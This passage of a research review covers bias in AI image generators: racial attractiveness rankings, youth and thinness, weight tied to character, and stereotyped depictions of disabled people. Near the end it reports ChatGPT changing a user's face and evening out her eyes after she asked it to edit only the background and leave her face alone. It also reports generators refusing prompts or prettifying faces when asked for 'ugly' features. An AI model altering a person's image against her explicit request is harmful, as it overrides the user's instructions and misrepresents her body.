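The researchers seem right to trust the human ratings on how attractive the faces are, and to use the programs only to compare patterns across many systems and groups. Collecting human ratings for 51,300 faces would be hard, but there is little reason to believe a program that scores Nano Banana Pro's faces below ordinary photographs when people prefer the generated faces. The human ratings are also limited, since all the raters were American.

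The generated faces' scores also varied more than the photographs' scores. Their variance was 1.53 times as large on the SCUT program and 2.79 times as large on the MEBeauty program, with many faces at the very attractive end. This complicates the idea that generators make every face look the same. But the faces came from 27 systems with very different average scores, so a single product could still have a narrow range. The systems also differed substantially in how much their faces varied under the same prompt.

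### A ranking by race

Three programs scored the attractiveness of faces made by 27 systems. Averaged across all systems and programs, faces from prompts asking for a White person scored highest. The SCUT program ranked White faces first and the MEBeauty program ranked Korean faces first, but all three programs put faces from Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian prompts in the last three places, with Nigerian prompts always last.

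Even within a broad group, scores varied with the word used in the prompt. Faces generated with "Nigerian" scored lower than those generated with "Black", "Mexican" lower than "Hispanic/Latino", and "Indian" lower than "South Asian". "Korean" scored higher than "East Asian".

The scoring programs may themselves favour White faces, so Alvero and colleagues had the same programs score photographs of real people. The programs did score White people higher than Black people in the photographs, but the gap was much larger in generated pictures. It was 0.23 in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures on SCUT, 0.38 and 0.74 on MEBeauty, and 0.03 and 0.17 on SwinFace.

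The researchers then compared generated faces only with photographs of people from the same group. If a program scores every Black face half a point too low, the penalty cancels out because it applies to both the photographs and the generated faces. The increase in score from photographs to generated faces was still larger for White faces than for Black faces, by 0.73, 0.69 and 0.45 standard deviations on the three programs.

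Finally, the researchers adjusted for apparent age, skin lightness, facial fat, blur and 38 other features, such as makeup and beards. About 77% of the White–Black gap remained on the SCUT program and 99% on the MEBeauty program. It disappeared on SwinFace, but SwinFace also supplied the 38 features, so the adjustment may have removed part of the attractiveness score itself. The checks don't rule out that a program raises a White face's score more than a Black face's for the same improvement, such as clearer skin, because the cancelling method would not detect this.

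Generators flatter everyone to some extent, since the volunteers rated generated faces above photographs in each of the six broad racial and ethnic groups. But a high score can hide a loss of variety. In *Imagining the Far East* (Lan, An and colleagues, 2025), 36 people from China, Japan and South Korea used three generators to draw an attractive East Asian woman. They were satisfied with only 43.7% of the 675 pictures. They complained most often that the faces looked Westernised, with sharp cheekbones, pointed chins, high noses and heavy makeup. Most had described a softer, rounder and more natural face as ideal. Most participants were young and all had been to university, so they may not represent taste across the region.

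*Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, a comparison of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 by Miriam Doh and colleagues, found that when the prompt included "Asian", both models drew only people who looked Chinese, Korean or Japanese, and none who looked Indian, Filipino or Iranian.

### Nearly everyone is young

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared the neutral faces from eight Western and Chinese generators with estimates of the world's population. All eight favoured people aged 20 to 39, who are about three in ten people worldwide but made up more than 80% of the faces from six of the generators. Children, teenagers and the middle-aged were much too rare, and people over 60 were rarer still. Four generators produced mostly men, two produced mostly women, and two were fairly balanced.

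Human raters also see mostly young adults in generated images. Dinkar and colleagues asked 60 women and non-binary people in Britain to guess the ages of people in 1,200 pictures from two generators, and 74% of the guesses were between 18 and 34. The prompts asked for many kinds of features, including wrinkles, so this was not simply the result of asking for young faces. The raters also placed 86.5% of the people in the three lightest of six skin types.

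The age range of generated faces may be narrowing. An age classifier estimated that faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 were younger and less varied in age than those from Stable Diffusion 2.1, although the newer model is better at following prompts and drawing skin. Such classifiers make mistakes and may underestimate age in smoother pictures, but people may also see those faces as younger.

### Thin women and muscular men

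The audit by Alvero and colleagues covered only faces. One of the main sources on bodies is the University of Toronto study, which used content analysis, a method in which researchers record the same list of features for every picture. Delaney Thibodeau and colleagues coded 300 pictures from DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, some of which showed athletes.

*How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia* (Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish, 2026) reports that the women in its AI-generated pictures were young (100%), thin (87.5%) and in revealing clothes (87.5%). The men were young (93.3%), lean (68.4%) and often muscular (54.2%). Pictures of athletes were more extreme, with 98.4% of the athletes lean, 93.4% muscular and all in revealing clothing. Non-athletes wore looser clothes and had more varied body sizes. When the prompt was only "an athlete", 90% of the pictures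 showed a man.

The neutral prompts, which asked for "a full-body portrait photo image" of a female or a male, produced 120 pictures. University Affairs reports that none showed a woman over 40, a physically disabled person or a bald man. More than 90% of the people had neat, shiny hair, clear skin and symmetrical faces. If half the pictures showed men, the absence of bald men among those 60 means that the generators probably make fewer than 5% of men bald.

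An earlier, smaller study by the same group, *The 'Ideal' Body According to AI*, suggests that image generators draw lean bodies whether or not the prompt asks for an athlete, but draw muscular ones much more often when it does. Half of its 48 pictures were of athletes. Body fat was low or very low in all of the athletes and 95.6% of the others, while muscularity was high in 91.7% of the athletes and 37.5% of the others.

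The Toronto researchers did not code a matching set of photographs, so their percentages describe the generated images but not how much those images differ from ordinary photographs. Judgements such as "lean" also depend on the coder. The complete absence of some kinds of people is stronger evidence, because a coder is unlikely to miss every bald man or every large body.

### Weight and character

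Warren, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Fatphobia*, tested whether DALL·E 3 connects weight with moral character. They chose 20 pairs of opposites, such as lazy and diligent, greedy and charitable, and poor and wealthy. For each of the 40 words, they generated 100 pictures with the prompt "photo of a person who is" followed by the word. Four people rated the weight of every person pictured against ten drawings of bodies, from extremely thin (1) to extremely fat (10). The researchers counted 6 or above as overweight or obese and 2 or below as underweight.

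None of the 2,023 people drawn for the positive words were fat, and only a few of those drawn for the negative words were. The average weight was 3.26 for positive words and 3.80 for negative ones.

| Pair (negative / positive) | Average weight, negative | Average weight, positive |
|---|---|---|
| gluttonous / moderate | 6.60 | 3.31 |
| greedy / charitable | 4.54 | 2.94 |
| lazy / diligent | 4.58 | 3.17 |
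| unintelligent / intelligent | 3.58 | 3.10 |
| disgusting / clean | 3.31 | 3.39 |
| poor / wealthy | 2.47 | 3.31 |

"Gluttonous" has an obvious connection with eating, so it inflates the overall difference between negative and positive words. Without that word and its opposite, the gap falls from about 0.54 to about 0.40. Most of the fat people came from five words: gluttonous, immoderate, lazy, unhealthy and greedy. For many of the other negative words, including "sinful", "immoral" and "bad", DALL·E 3 drew no fat people. The people it drew for these words were still slightly heavier than those for the opposite words, but a viewer would hardly notice a difference of 0.3 on a ten-point scale.

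DALL·E 3 drew 87% of poor people as underweight, though the researchers point out that in the United States poverty often goes with fatness. The word "healthy" produced underweight people 46% of the time and no fat people.

Across all 40 words, 3.4% of the people pictured were overweight or obese, compared with about 73% of American adults. Another 24.4% were underweight, compared with 1.6% of American adults.

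The comparison uses American figures, and rates of overweight are lower in many other countries, although almost none are close to 3.4%. The American figures also come from body mass index, while the raters judged bodies by eye, often in loose clothes, so someone just over the line for overweight may look average to a rater. This difference in method is less likely to explain the gap in obesity, which is usually visible. About 42% of American adults are obese, compared with 2.1% of the people in the pictures.

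### Asking for a larger body

A user can get a picture of a fat person by asking a generator for one, but the picture may be worse. Aisha Sobey gave a re:publica talk on how nine free generators left out fat people, and published the study behind it as *The thinness of GenAI* (2025). Sobey compared 649 pictures, some from prompts that asked for a larger body and some from prompts that didn't mention size.

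Prompts for larger bodies produced pictures with fewer positive expressions and more mistakes and anomalies. Some of the pictures also broke the generators' own content rules. A likely reason for the mistakes is that the models were trained on fewer pictures of fat people, though Sobey's comparison can't confirm this. The difference in expressions is harder to explain that way. Because of that difference, a charity that asks for a cheerful group of people of all sizes may get thin people smiling and fat people looking glum.

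Sobey analysed the pictures by close reading and grouped them into themes. This method is better for noticing problems nobody had thought to count than for estimating how common they are. Another analyst might also have classified some expressions differently.

### Body size in the newest systems

Most of this evidence is about generators that have since been replaced. DALL·E 3 came out in 2023, and the Toronto and Sobey studies appeared in 2025. Alvero and colleagues included 2026 systems but looked only at faces. As of December 2026, no published audit appears to have measured the body sizes that GPT Image 2, Midjourney v8 or Nano Banana 2 produce by default.

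The closest thing to a recent audit is in *EquiSteer* (2026), which presents a method for making generators' output more balanced. Its developers counted slim, average and heavy people in 1,000 pictures for each of several professions, but they used SDXL, from 2023, and SANA-1.5, an open model. Both models drew the three body types in unequal shares. The imbalance was larger in SANA-1.5, the newer of the two, so it does not necessarily shrink with each new model.

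The developers also found that their results depended on the labelling tool. They first labelled the bodies with CLIP, then relabelled them with GPT-4o, whose labels agreed well with people's. On the same pictures, CLIP made the original imbalance in SDXL look larger (0.317 against 0.257) and the developers' correction look much less effective. An audit of bodies that relies on CLIP may therefore be wrong in either direction. Other researchers label bodies by eye. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), for example, sorts people into three body types by proportions, muscle tone and overall shape.

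Newer generators could be better or worse than DALL·E 3 in this respect. Developers may have added varied bodies on purpose, or tuning for attractive pictures may have made the people in them thinner. Guessing which is risky, because two ways of measuring faces from the same generators gave opposite trends. Repeating the study by Warren and colleagues on a current system would take 4,000 pictures and a few raters.

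### Asking for something ugly

Users sometimes ask for features that beauty standards treat as flaws, such as thin lips, a hooked nose or frizzy hair. Dinkar and colleagues expected generators to have trouble producing them. They had GPT-4 list positive, negative and neutral adjectives for parts of the body, combined these with "man", "woman" and "non-binary person", and produced 5,984 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite. Sixty raters judged 1,200 of the pictures on questions such as how well each matched its prompt.

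The resistance did not show up clearly, as pictures from negative prompts did not match their prompts significantly worse overall than pictures from positive ones. But the researchers found striking individual failures. The women in the pictures for "narrow lips" had full lips, and some men who should have had deep wrinkles had smooth skin. In the pictures for "a hooked nose", one man had horns and none of the noses was hooked.

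About 22% of all ratings described a picture as at least somewhat sexualised, although F-Lite's developers had advertised its training data as safe for work. The researchers also report that negative prompts led to more sexualised pictures, but the comparison was mainly with neutral prompts for women, which had the lowest ratings. Positive prompts for men also produced more sexualised pictures than those neutral prompts, so the effect was not limited to "ugly" features. By the same reading of the statistics, positive prompts for women produced the most exaggeratedly ugly faces, which is strange enough that someone should repeat these comparisons before anyone relies on them.

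In a test before their study, Lan and colleagues found that when they used words like "ugly", the image generators refused to draw the picture, changed only the clothes or distorted the face. A woman with a large nose and bad skin who wants a picture of someone like her could therefore get a refusal, a caricature or a prettier person.

Users of some generators can also supply a negative prompt, a list of things the picture should not contain. Dinkar and colleagues found lists in the guidance for two models that included terms such as "disfigured face" and "missing limbs", and one list included "ugly". Most of these terms are meant to prevent drawing errors like a third arm. But they don't distinguish such errors from a real person's scar or amputation, so the same list could steer the generator away from those too.

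### Beautiful and good

Miriam Doh and colleagues asked whether image generators reproduce the halo effect, the tendency to assume that attractive people are also kinder and cleverer. They generated 26,400 faces from prompts of the form "front photo of an intelligent Black woman", 200 for each combination. The traits were intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability, happiness and their opposites. They also generated "attractive" and "unattractive" faces for comparison.

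Next, two programs turned each face into a long list of numbers, with similar faces getting similar lists. For each trait the researchers calculated

L = average distance to the "unattractive" faces − average distance to the "attractive" faces

If L is positive, the faces are more like the attractive ones. In both versions of Stable Diffusion, L was positive for faces generated from positive traits and negative for faces generated from negative traits, in every group tested. Only the score for sociable Asian men was not statistically significant.

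This is good evidence of an association, but not of a large one. Each set had 200 faces, so every comparison used 40,000 distances, enough to make even a tiny difference statistically significant. In a second analysis, the researchers compared how strongly "attractive" faces correlated with faces for positive traits and with faces for negative traits. The two correlations differed by between 0.01 and 0.10 for nearly every group.

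It is also unclear what makes the faces similar. Happy, sociable, trustworthy and attractive people may all be smiling, and a smile alone would make their faces more alike. Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly showed unhappiness through exaggerated frowns. In version 3.5, unhappy women also looked older and less groomed, and wore no makeup. These differences go beyond expression, but the researchers judged them by eye and did not measure them.

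They did not ask human raters whether their "attractive" faces were attractive. Alvero and colleagues later ran almost all of the same pictures through their three programs, which scored faces from "attractive" prompts far higher than faces from "unattractive" ones.

The studies by Doh's team and by Warren and colleagues both gave generators words for character traits and looked at the resulting pictures. Neither tested whether a generator asked for a fat or plain person adds a sofa, a messy room or a stupid expression. For weight, the closest evidence is Sobey's finding about facial expressions.

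### Do the pictures only mirror advertising?

A developer might reply that generators merely reproduce an internet full of advertisements and stock photographs of slim young people. If so, the problem would lie with photographers, casting directors and the people who hire them, and generated pictures would add nothing new.

How generated images compare with photographs depends heavily on which photographs are used. Alvero and colleagues made the comparison separately for each of six photograph collections. The table gives the average gap across all 27 generators, in standard deviations. A negative number means the photographs scored higher.

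| Photographs of real people | SCUT program | MEBeauty program | SwinFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 1.37 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| IdenProf | 1.82 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SCUT-FBP5500 | 0.48 | 0.18 | −0.98 |
| MEBeauty | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.78 |
| Chicago Face Database | 1.98 | 1.08 | 0.39 |
| London Set | 1.52 | 0.70 | −0.22 |

The gap in attractiveness between generated and real faces is very large on the two main programs when the real faces come from the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits. It nearly disappears when they come from MEBeauty, a collection assembled for research on beauty, whose faces may be more attractive than average. IdenProf, a set of pictures of people in recognisable jobs, is the closest of the six collections to stock photography, and the generated faces were clearly more attractive than its faces on all three programs. This counts against the idea that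 the generators only copy how working people look on the web, although IdenProf is not a sample of advertising.

The best test would compare a generator's faces with the pictures it learned from. Developers of current products don't publish those pictures, so Alvero and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020, and FFHQ, the portraits it learned from. The two main programs scored StyleGAN2's faces as more attractive than the portraits, by 0.45 and 0.39 standard deviations. Faces from the 27 newer generators scored 1.25 and 0.87 standard deviations above the same portraits. So a generator can produce faces that score as more attractive than its own training pictures, and the newer generators exceeded the portraits by more than StyleGAN2 did. However, the StyleGAN2 sample had only 211 faces, and SwinFace did not reproduce the pattern.

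Every program also exaggerated the ranking by race, with a wider gap between White and Black faces in its generated pictures than in photographs.

Evidence about bodies is much weaker on this point. Warren and colleagues compared the bodies in DALL·E 3 images with those of the American population, not with those in American advertising. Fat people are rare in advertisements too, and nobody has counted whether they are rarer in generated pictures. A researcher could settle this by taking prompts such as "woman jogging in a park", collecting the first hundred results for each from a stock photography site, and rating the generated and stock bodies against the same ten drawings. If the two sets matched, the objection would hold for bodies, but generators would still make it cheaper to produce pictures of the same narrow range of people.

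## How generators depict disabled people

Image generators leave disabled people out of pictures, draw them as stereotypes, and sometimes cannot draw a person whose body the user has described exactly, such as a woman whose left arm ends below the elbow. Researchers have studied the stereotypes in much more detail than the other two failures.

### Missing from the default output

None of the Toronto team's 120 pictures from neutral prompts showed anyone with a physical disability, but the sample is small. If one in fifty people in ordinary photographs had a visible disability, a representative sample of 120 would include none of them about 9% of the time. If the figure were one in twenty, that would happen only 0.2% of the time.

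In July 2026, Lichtenberg and colleagues released INCLUDE-BENCH, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). They gave 352 prompts to 17 generators and asked for 20 pictures per prompt, which made 119,680 pictures. One eighth of the prompts mentioned no impairment. A program sorted the pictures into ten clusters by visual similarity, and wheelchairs dominated two of them. Prompts that mentioned no impairment were not among the main sources of either cluster, which fits the claim that disabled people rarely appear unless a prompt asks for them. The researchers did not report how many of the 14,960 pictures from these prompts showed a visible disability, which would measure this directly.

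### A wheelchair in almost every picture

Research on the stereotypes began with disabled people's judgements. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack 2024) reported on eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people found that the generators reduced each disability to a stock figure. The participants identified 17 kinds of stereotype. Some pictures showed unhappy wheelchair users or badly drawn equipment, and others made disabled people look like superheroes or horror film characters. Participants generally preferred pictures of disabled people doing ordinary things.

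Tevissen (2024), in *Disability Representations*, counted some of these features in pictures generated from the prompts "a disabled man" and "a disabled woman". Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL·E 3 produced 50 pictures for each prompt, and SDXL Turbo, a smaller and faster model, produced 2,000. Human annotators recorded what each picture showed. The table gives percentages, with men before women.

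| Generator | In a wheelchair | Looks over 40 | Looks sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | 99.9 / 99.9 | 98.7 / 61.5 | 52.3 / 9.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 98 / 98 | 92 / 72 | 62 / 40 |
| Midjourney v6 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 54 | 78 / 78 |
| DALL·E 3 | 98 / 100 | 16 / 16 | 0 / 0 |

All four generators drew wheelchairs almost every time, but they differed greatly in the age and mood of the people. DALL·E 3 mostly drew young people, never drew a sad one, and often exaggerated their strength. It also made the only picture in the study that clearly showed a disabled person without a wheelchair. Tevissen suspected that the system was adding hidden instructions to the prompts, which is plausible because OpenAI has said that ChatGPT rewrites prompts. Tevissen also asked whether replacing one bias with another solves the problem.

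The figures for sadness are the least reliable. The annotators answered "hard to say" for 30% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of men and 38% of its pictures of women.

### Who appears when the prompt says "disabled"

INCLUDE-BENCH covers more disabilities and more situations. Its 352 prompts are 44 descriptions, each written in eight versions. One version mentions no impairment, and the others describe the person as disabled, impaired, mobility impaired, blind, deaf, deafblind or mute. Some descriptions are plain portraits. Others specify an age, gender or race, or add a place such as a museum, and 19 add an activity such as reading a book. Comparing versions of the same description shows how the disability word changes the image. The researchers left out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because these are harder to see.

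Programs did all the measuring. One cropped each picture to the largest person in it, and another estimated that person's age, gender and race. For each type of person, the researchers then calculated an identity ratio:

R = (share of pictures showing that type under a disability word) / (share showing that type under no impairment)

Old white women's share of the pictures from "disabled" prompts was 11.4 times their share of the pictures from prompts that mentioned no impairment. The table gives some of the other ratios.

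| Type of person | Disabled | Mobility impaired | Blind | Mute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old white women | 11.40 | 19.62 | 5.45 | 0.92 |
| Old white men | 7.50 | 9.37 | 7.19 | 1.83 |
| Old Asian men | 3.09 | 2.91 | 5.49 | 2.97 |
| Middle-aged white women | 1.88 | 2.68 | 1.69 | 0.73 |
| Young white men | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| Young white women | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Young Asian men | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

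Generators rarely draw old people by default, so the ratio could reach 11.4 even if old white women were a minority of the disabled people in the pictures. Some increase in old people is realistic because disability becomes more common with age, but the ratio does not separate this pattern from exaggeration. The program that estimated age may also have overestimated the ages of people in wheelchairs.

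The clearest pattern in these results is by age. Under "disabled", all six old and middle-aged types that the researchers listed had ratios above 1, and all four young types had ratios below 1. Race also matters, since the ratio for old white men was more than twice that for old Asian men. But the researchers' conclusion that the pictures underrepresent disabled people who are not white is too broad, because old and middle-aged Asian men both had ratios above 1.

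In the generated images, men in wheelchairs tended to appear in public, for example commuting or playing sports, while women in wheelchairs tended to be at home or in cafés. Pictures of blind people often showed elderly men or people in blindfolds. Pictures of deaf people were often hard to distinguish from pictures of people with no impairment, but when the prompt involved communication, they often emphasised the hands.

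### How varied the pictures are

The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different pictures a set contains. CLIP, the program that matches pictures with text, first turns each of the n pictures into a list of numbers. Comparing every pair of lists gives a table of similarities, K, in which identical pictures score 1 and completely unrelated pictures score 0. The score is then

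Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. These are numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the set divides into distinct kinds of picture.

A set of twenty identical pictures scores 1, and a set of twenty completely unrelated pictures scores 20. If ten pictures are copies of one image and ten are copies of an unrelated image, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, and the score is 2. If the split is 18 and 2, the score is only about 1.4, because most of the pictures are the same.

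Both wheelchair clusters scored 1.96 for variety, the lowest of the ten clusters. The most varied cluster, which often showed people walking, commuting or visiting museums, scored 2.86. All the scores are low because CLIP rates any two pictures of people as fairly similar. A cluster of people studying and writing scored 2.05, only slightly higher than the wheelchair clusters, so low variety is not unique to pictures of wheelchairs.

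Pictures from prompts that mentioned a disability were consistently less varied than pictures from the matching no-impairment prompts. The terms "disabled" and "mobility impaired" reduced variety the most.

### Why the usual match score rewards the wheelchair

Researchers usually check whether a picture fits its prompt with a CLIP score, which measures how similar the CLIP model's numerical representations of the two are. In INCLUDE-BENCH, the two wheelchair clusters scored 0.24 and 0.22, and the cluster with many blindfolds scored 0.20. Clusters of people cooking, studying or working scored lower, at 0.16 or 0.17.

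CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web. A caption is more likely to mention disability when the picture shows a sign of it, so CLIP learned to connect the word with wheelchairs. A picture of a woman with epilepsy at her desk may show no sign of her epilepsy, so CLIP will give it a low score for "a disabled person" even though it is accurate.

Suppose that for the prompt "a disabled person", one generator draws ten wheelchair users, and another draws one wheelchair user, one person with a hearing aid and eight people with no visible sign of disability. The second set is closer to reality, but the first will almost certainly get a higher CLIP score, so a developer who chooses between the generators by CLIP score will choose the one with the stereotype.

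The same bias can enter earlier, when training data is assembled. LAION used CLIP to discard web images that matched their captions poorly, which may have removed many photographs of people whose captions mentioned a disability that wasn't visible in the picture.

The wording of the prompts may have affected the comparison between clusters. The wheelchair clusters came mostly from prompts that used "mobility impaired" or "disabled", and CLIP may give those phrases higher scores whatever the picture shows. A better test would compare the scores of pictures with and without a wheelchair that came from the same prompt.

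### Warmth and competence

The stereotype content model is a theory that people judge social groups on warmth (whether they seem friendly and trustworthy) and competence (whether they seem capable). In surveys, people often judge disabled people to be warm but less competent. These judgments can lead to pity and to treating disabled adults as if they needed protection.

Lichtenberg and colleagues applied the theory to generated pictures. They wrote descriptions of warm people, using words such as "friendly", and of cold people, using words such as "selfish". CLIP turned each description into a list of numbers. The researchers averaged the lists for each kind of description, subtracted the cold average from the warm one and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, δ, that runs from cold to warm. The warmth score of a picture with the list I is then

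warmth score = I · δ

The score is higher the further the picture lies in the warm direction. The competence score works the same way, with words such as "smart" and "lazy".

Pictures from the prompts "disabled", "impaired" and "mobility impaired" scored lowest on both warmth and competence. Pictures of people with no impairment scored highest on competence, and pictures of blind, deaf, deafblind and mute people generally fell in between. Adding a place or an activity to the prompt raised both scores for the three lowest groups, and activities raised competence the most. For example, a picture of a disabled person reading a book will tend to score higher on competence than a bare portrait of one.

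The low warmth scores contradict the surveys. The researchers note that tests of automatic associations have found that people view disabled people negatively on both warmth and competence, so survey answers may partly reflect politeness. But CLIP may also connect wheelchairs with negative words, in which case the scores would reflect CLIP's associations as much as the generators' output. Scoring photographs of the same smiling actor in a wheelchair and in an armchair would help separate the two explanations. No human raters judged the warmth or competence of the people in the pictures. The researchers list the lack of disabled annotators as a limitation.

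### "Disability" usually means a mobility impairment

In July 2025, Tian and colleagues asked SDXL and DALL·E 3 for 100 pictures each of "a person with a disability", a person with a mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures from the general prompt were to the pictures of specific disabilities.

| Average similarity to "a person with a disability" | SDXL | DALL·E 3 |
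|---|---|---|
| Mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blind | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Deaf | 0.82 | 0.79 |

For both generators, the general pictures were most similar to the pictures of mobility impairment. They were more similar to that category than to the other two by about 0.09 for SDXL and 0.05 for DALL·E 3, so DALL·E 3 has roughly half the skew.

CLIP also responds to lighting and backgrounds, so some of the similarity may come from style. But Tevissen's annotators found wheelchairs in nearly every picture from three of the same developers' models and Midjourney, which suggests that style is not the main explanation.

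### Sad pictures of mental illness

In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues asked the two generators for 300 pictures each of people with depression, bipolar disorder or an anxiety disorder. They expected the comparison to show the effect of safeguards, because OpenAI had done much more than SDXL's developers to filter DALL·E 3's training data and to vary how it portrays people.

The researchers had one program describe the mood of each picture and a second program classify the description as positive, neutral or negative. The second program classified the overall mood as negative in 99.3% of SDXL's pictures and 88% of DALL·E 3's.

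Human raters reached the opposite result from the program. Three raters compared pairs of pictures, one from each generator, and chose the DALL·E 3 picture as the one with the more negative mood 66 times out of 93. The researchers think the raters reacted to whole scenes, while the program relied on obvious signs such as facial expressions. DALL·E 3 often showed people alone in dark or muted rooms. The researchers suggest that efforts to make pictures more varied may have added these gloomy details.

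The sample was very small. The 93 choices came from three people judging the same 31 pairs, including one repeat, so the choices were not independent. One rater chose DALL·E 3 in 27 of the 31 pairs, but the other two chose it in 19 and 20, which chance could easily explain. Agreement between the raters was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers did not ask the raters whether they were disabled. The two generators also differ in many ways besides their safeguards.

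The raters also found pictures of mental illness more negative than pictures of physical and sensory disabilities in 46 of 48 comparisons for SDXL and 41 of 48 for DALL·E 3. These counts do not support the researchers' suggestion that DALL·E 3 widened the gap.

### Autism and neurodivergence

Neurodivergence covers ways of thinking and perceiving that differ from what is typical, including autism, ADHD and dyslexia. These conditions usually have no visible sign, so a generated image either includes an invented one or leaves the condition invisible.

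In *Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum*, Wodziński, Rządeczka and colleagues tested how five families of generators depict autism, using an older and a newer model from most of them. Two of the researchers are autistic. They wrote 53 prompts about autistic people and about autism in general, and matching control prompts that left out the word "autistic" or replaced "autism" with "neurotypicality". Trained coders checked each picture for ten stereotypes, such as a child, a boy or man, a white person, a puzzle piece, the colour blue, isolation and negative or flat emotion.

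The autism pictures contained about three or four of the ten stereotypes on average, significantly more than the control pictures for every generator. They showed 281 male and 86 female figures. Autistic people often appeared alone or absorbed in an object, while people in the control pictures interacted more with each other. Most of the generators drew a puzzle piece even when the prompt said to leave it out. Many autistic people dislike this symbol because it suggests that something is missing from them.

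A weakness of the score is that a picture of a white boy gets three points even if nothing else about it is stereotyped. Some autistic people are white boys, so the problem is how often such pictures appear. Scoring the controls the same way partly deals with this.

The researchers concluded that newer models were no less stereotyped overall, but the scores of individual models moved in opposite directions. Stable Diffusion's score fell from 3.92 to 2.74 between versions 1.6 and 3.5, while DALL·E's rose from 2.91 to 3.53. Better picture quality therefore did not reliably bring better representation.

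### Hospitals, pity and superheroes

Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, sorted the stereotypes from the 2024 focus groups that could apply to a single picture into four groups:

- Pictures that invite pity, for example by showing people who look sad, lonely or in pain.
- Extreme pictures, such as people with glowing limbs, capes or horror-film surroundings.
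- Pictures centred on healthcare or death, for example with hospital beds, or with clouds and rainbows that suggest heaven.
- Pictures with wrong or badly drawn assistive technology (equipment such as wheelchairs and hearing aids), including a blindfold on a blind person.

One study used DALL·E 3 to draw people with 20 conditions, from diabetes to schizophrenia, some of them doing everyday things. Two researchers coded the pictures independently and agreed least about healthcare and death, with a kappa of 0.37. Their raw agreement on that group was still 90%, and a low kappa with high raw agreement usually means that a category is rare. Wodziński and colleagues found that medical themes were almost absent from pictures of autism. Medical settings may therefore be less common than wheelchairs or sad faces, although nobody appears to have counted them across many generators.

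The researchers coded a medical setting as a stereotype only when the prompt had not asked for one. A picture of a person with epilepsy at a doctor's appointment is realistic, but it gives a strange impression if the prompt "a person with epilepsy" regularly produces images set in a clinic. Some participants disagreed, including one who thought that a medical facility and a book about epilepsy represented the condition very well.

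The researchers showed the pictures to 103 people in the United States, 35 of whom said they were disabled. Before receiving any guidance on stereotypes, participants rated on a 7-point scale how well each picture represented the person. Pictures with stereotypes averaged 3.86, and pictures without them averaged 4.62. Disabled participants tended to rate the stereotyped pictures lower than other participants did, but there were too few of them for a statistical comparison.

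### Asking for a missing limb

Image generators sometimes get a body wrong even when the user describes it precisely. In the summer of 2025, the former Australian Paralympic swimmer Jess Smith uploaded a photograph of herself to ChatGPT and asked for a better headshot, specifying that her left arm was missing from below the elbow. According to the BBC's *AI couldn't picture a woman like me*, she repeatedly got a woman with two arms or with a metal device in place of the missing one. When she tried again in October, ChatGPT produced an accurate picture. OpenAI told the BBC that it had recently made "meaningful improvements" to its image model.

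When Smith asked ChatGPT why it kept failing, it replied that it did not have enough data. A chatbot's explanation of its own errors is weak evidence, but this one is plausible. A generator learns which features usually appear together, and nearly every body in its training images has two arms, so a prompt for a person with one arm has to overcome a very strong pattern. Training on human ratings may make this harder. Raters who mark down pictures with missing fingers or limbs are usually trying to remove drawing errors, but a reward model trained on their choices may also learn to penalise real limb differences.

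One person's success does not show that the problem is solved. Another app also failed to draw Smith with one arm. The BBC interviewed Naomi Bowman, who has sight in one eye and asked ChatGPT to blur the background of a photograph. It changed her face and evened out her eyes, even after she mentioned her eye condition and asked it to leave her face alone. Leaving out a feature that Smith requested and making a change that Bowman did not request are different mistakes, so a system could fix one and still make the other.

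Other researchers in 2025 and 2026 also found that image generators had difficulty depicting people with limb differences. In interviews by Mack and colleagues, a participant asked DALL·E 3 for "a person with one arm" and got several people with an arm in a cast or sling. She got closer by asking for a prosthetic arm, but many people with a limb difference do not use one. *AJAHR* (2025) describes a program that reconstructs 3D bodies from photographs. Its developers judged that leading generative models could not produce enough good pictures of amputees to train it, so they made more than a million by removing limbs from digital models of the body.

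Tools that make 3D avatars have a related problem. Many of them draw an avatar from several angles and use an image generator to judge and improve its realism. If that generator is biased toward two complete arms, it will tend to change an avatar that has only one. *Toward Inclusive Avatar Design with Limb Differences Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes newer methods that allow for missing limbs, but two of them can only end a limb at or near a joint. A user whose arm ends halfway down the forearm could not get an accurate avatar from either.

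As of December 2026, no published audit appears to have systematically tested how the newest chat-based tools, such as GPT Image 2, depict limb differences. A simple test would be to ask each tool for 50 pictures of a woman whose left arm ends below the elbow, and count how many show the limb difference on the correct arm, at the correct length and without an unrequested prosthesis. Researchers could also ask each tool to change only the background of real photographs, with the consent of the people in them, and count how often it altered their bodies.

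Users can sometimes get a better picture by rewriting the prompt. But when Cynthia Bennett and colleagues asked 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs to write and edit their own prompts for *Toward Community-Led Evaluations* (2025), the edits largely failed to improve the pictures.

One participant in the 2026 interviews had done the nails of a blind client, who said she puts a finger inside a glass to feel when it is full. The participant asked DALL·E 3 for a picture of a blind woman pouring milk this way. After five pictures without the finger in the glass, she began to doubt her memory and said, "maybe it's not a thing."

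### Does a disabled person have to look disabled?

Critics object when image generators show every disabled person in a wheelchair. But readers of a charity's leaflet about disability may not understand why it includes a picture of a woman with no visible disability buying bread.

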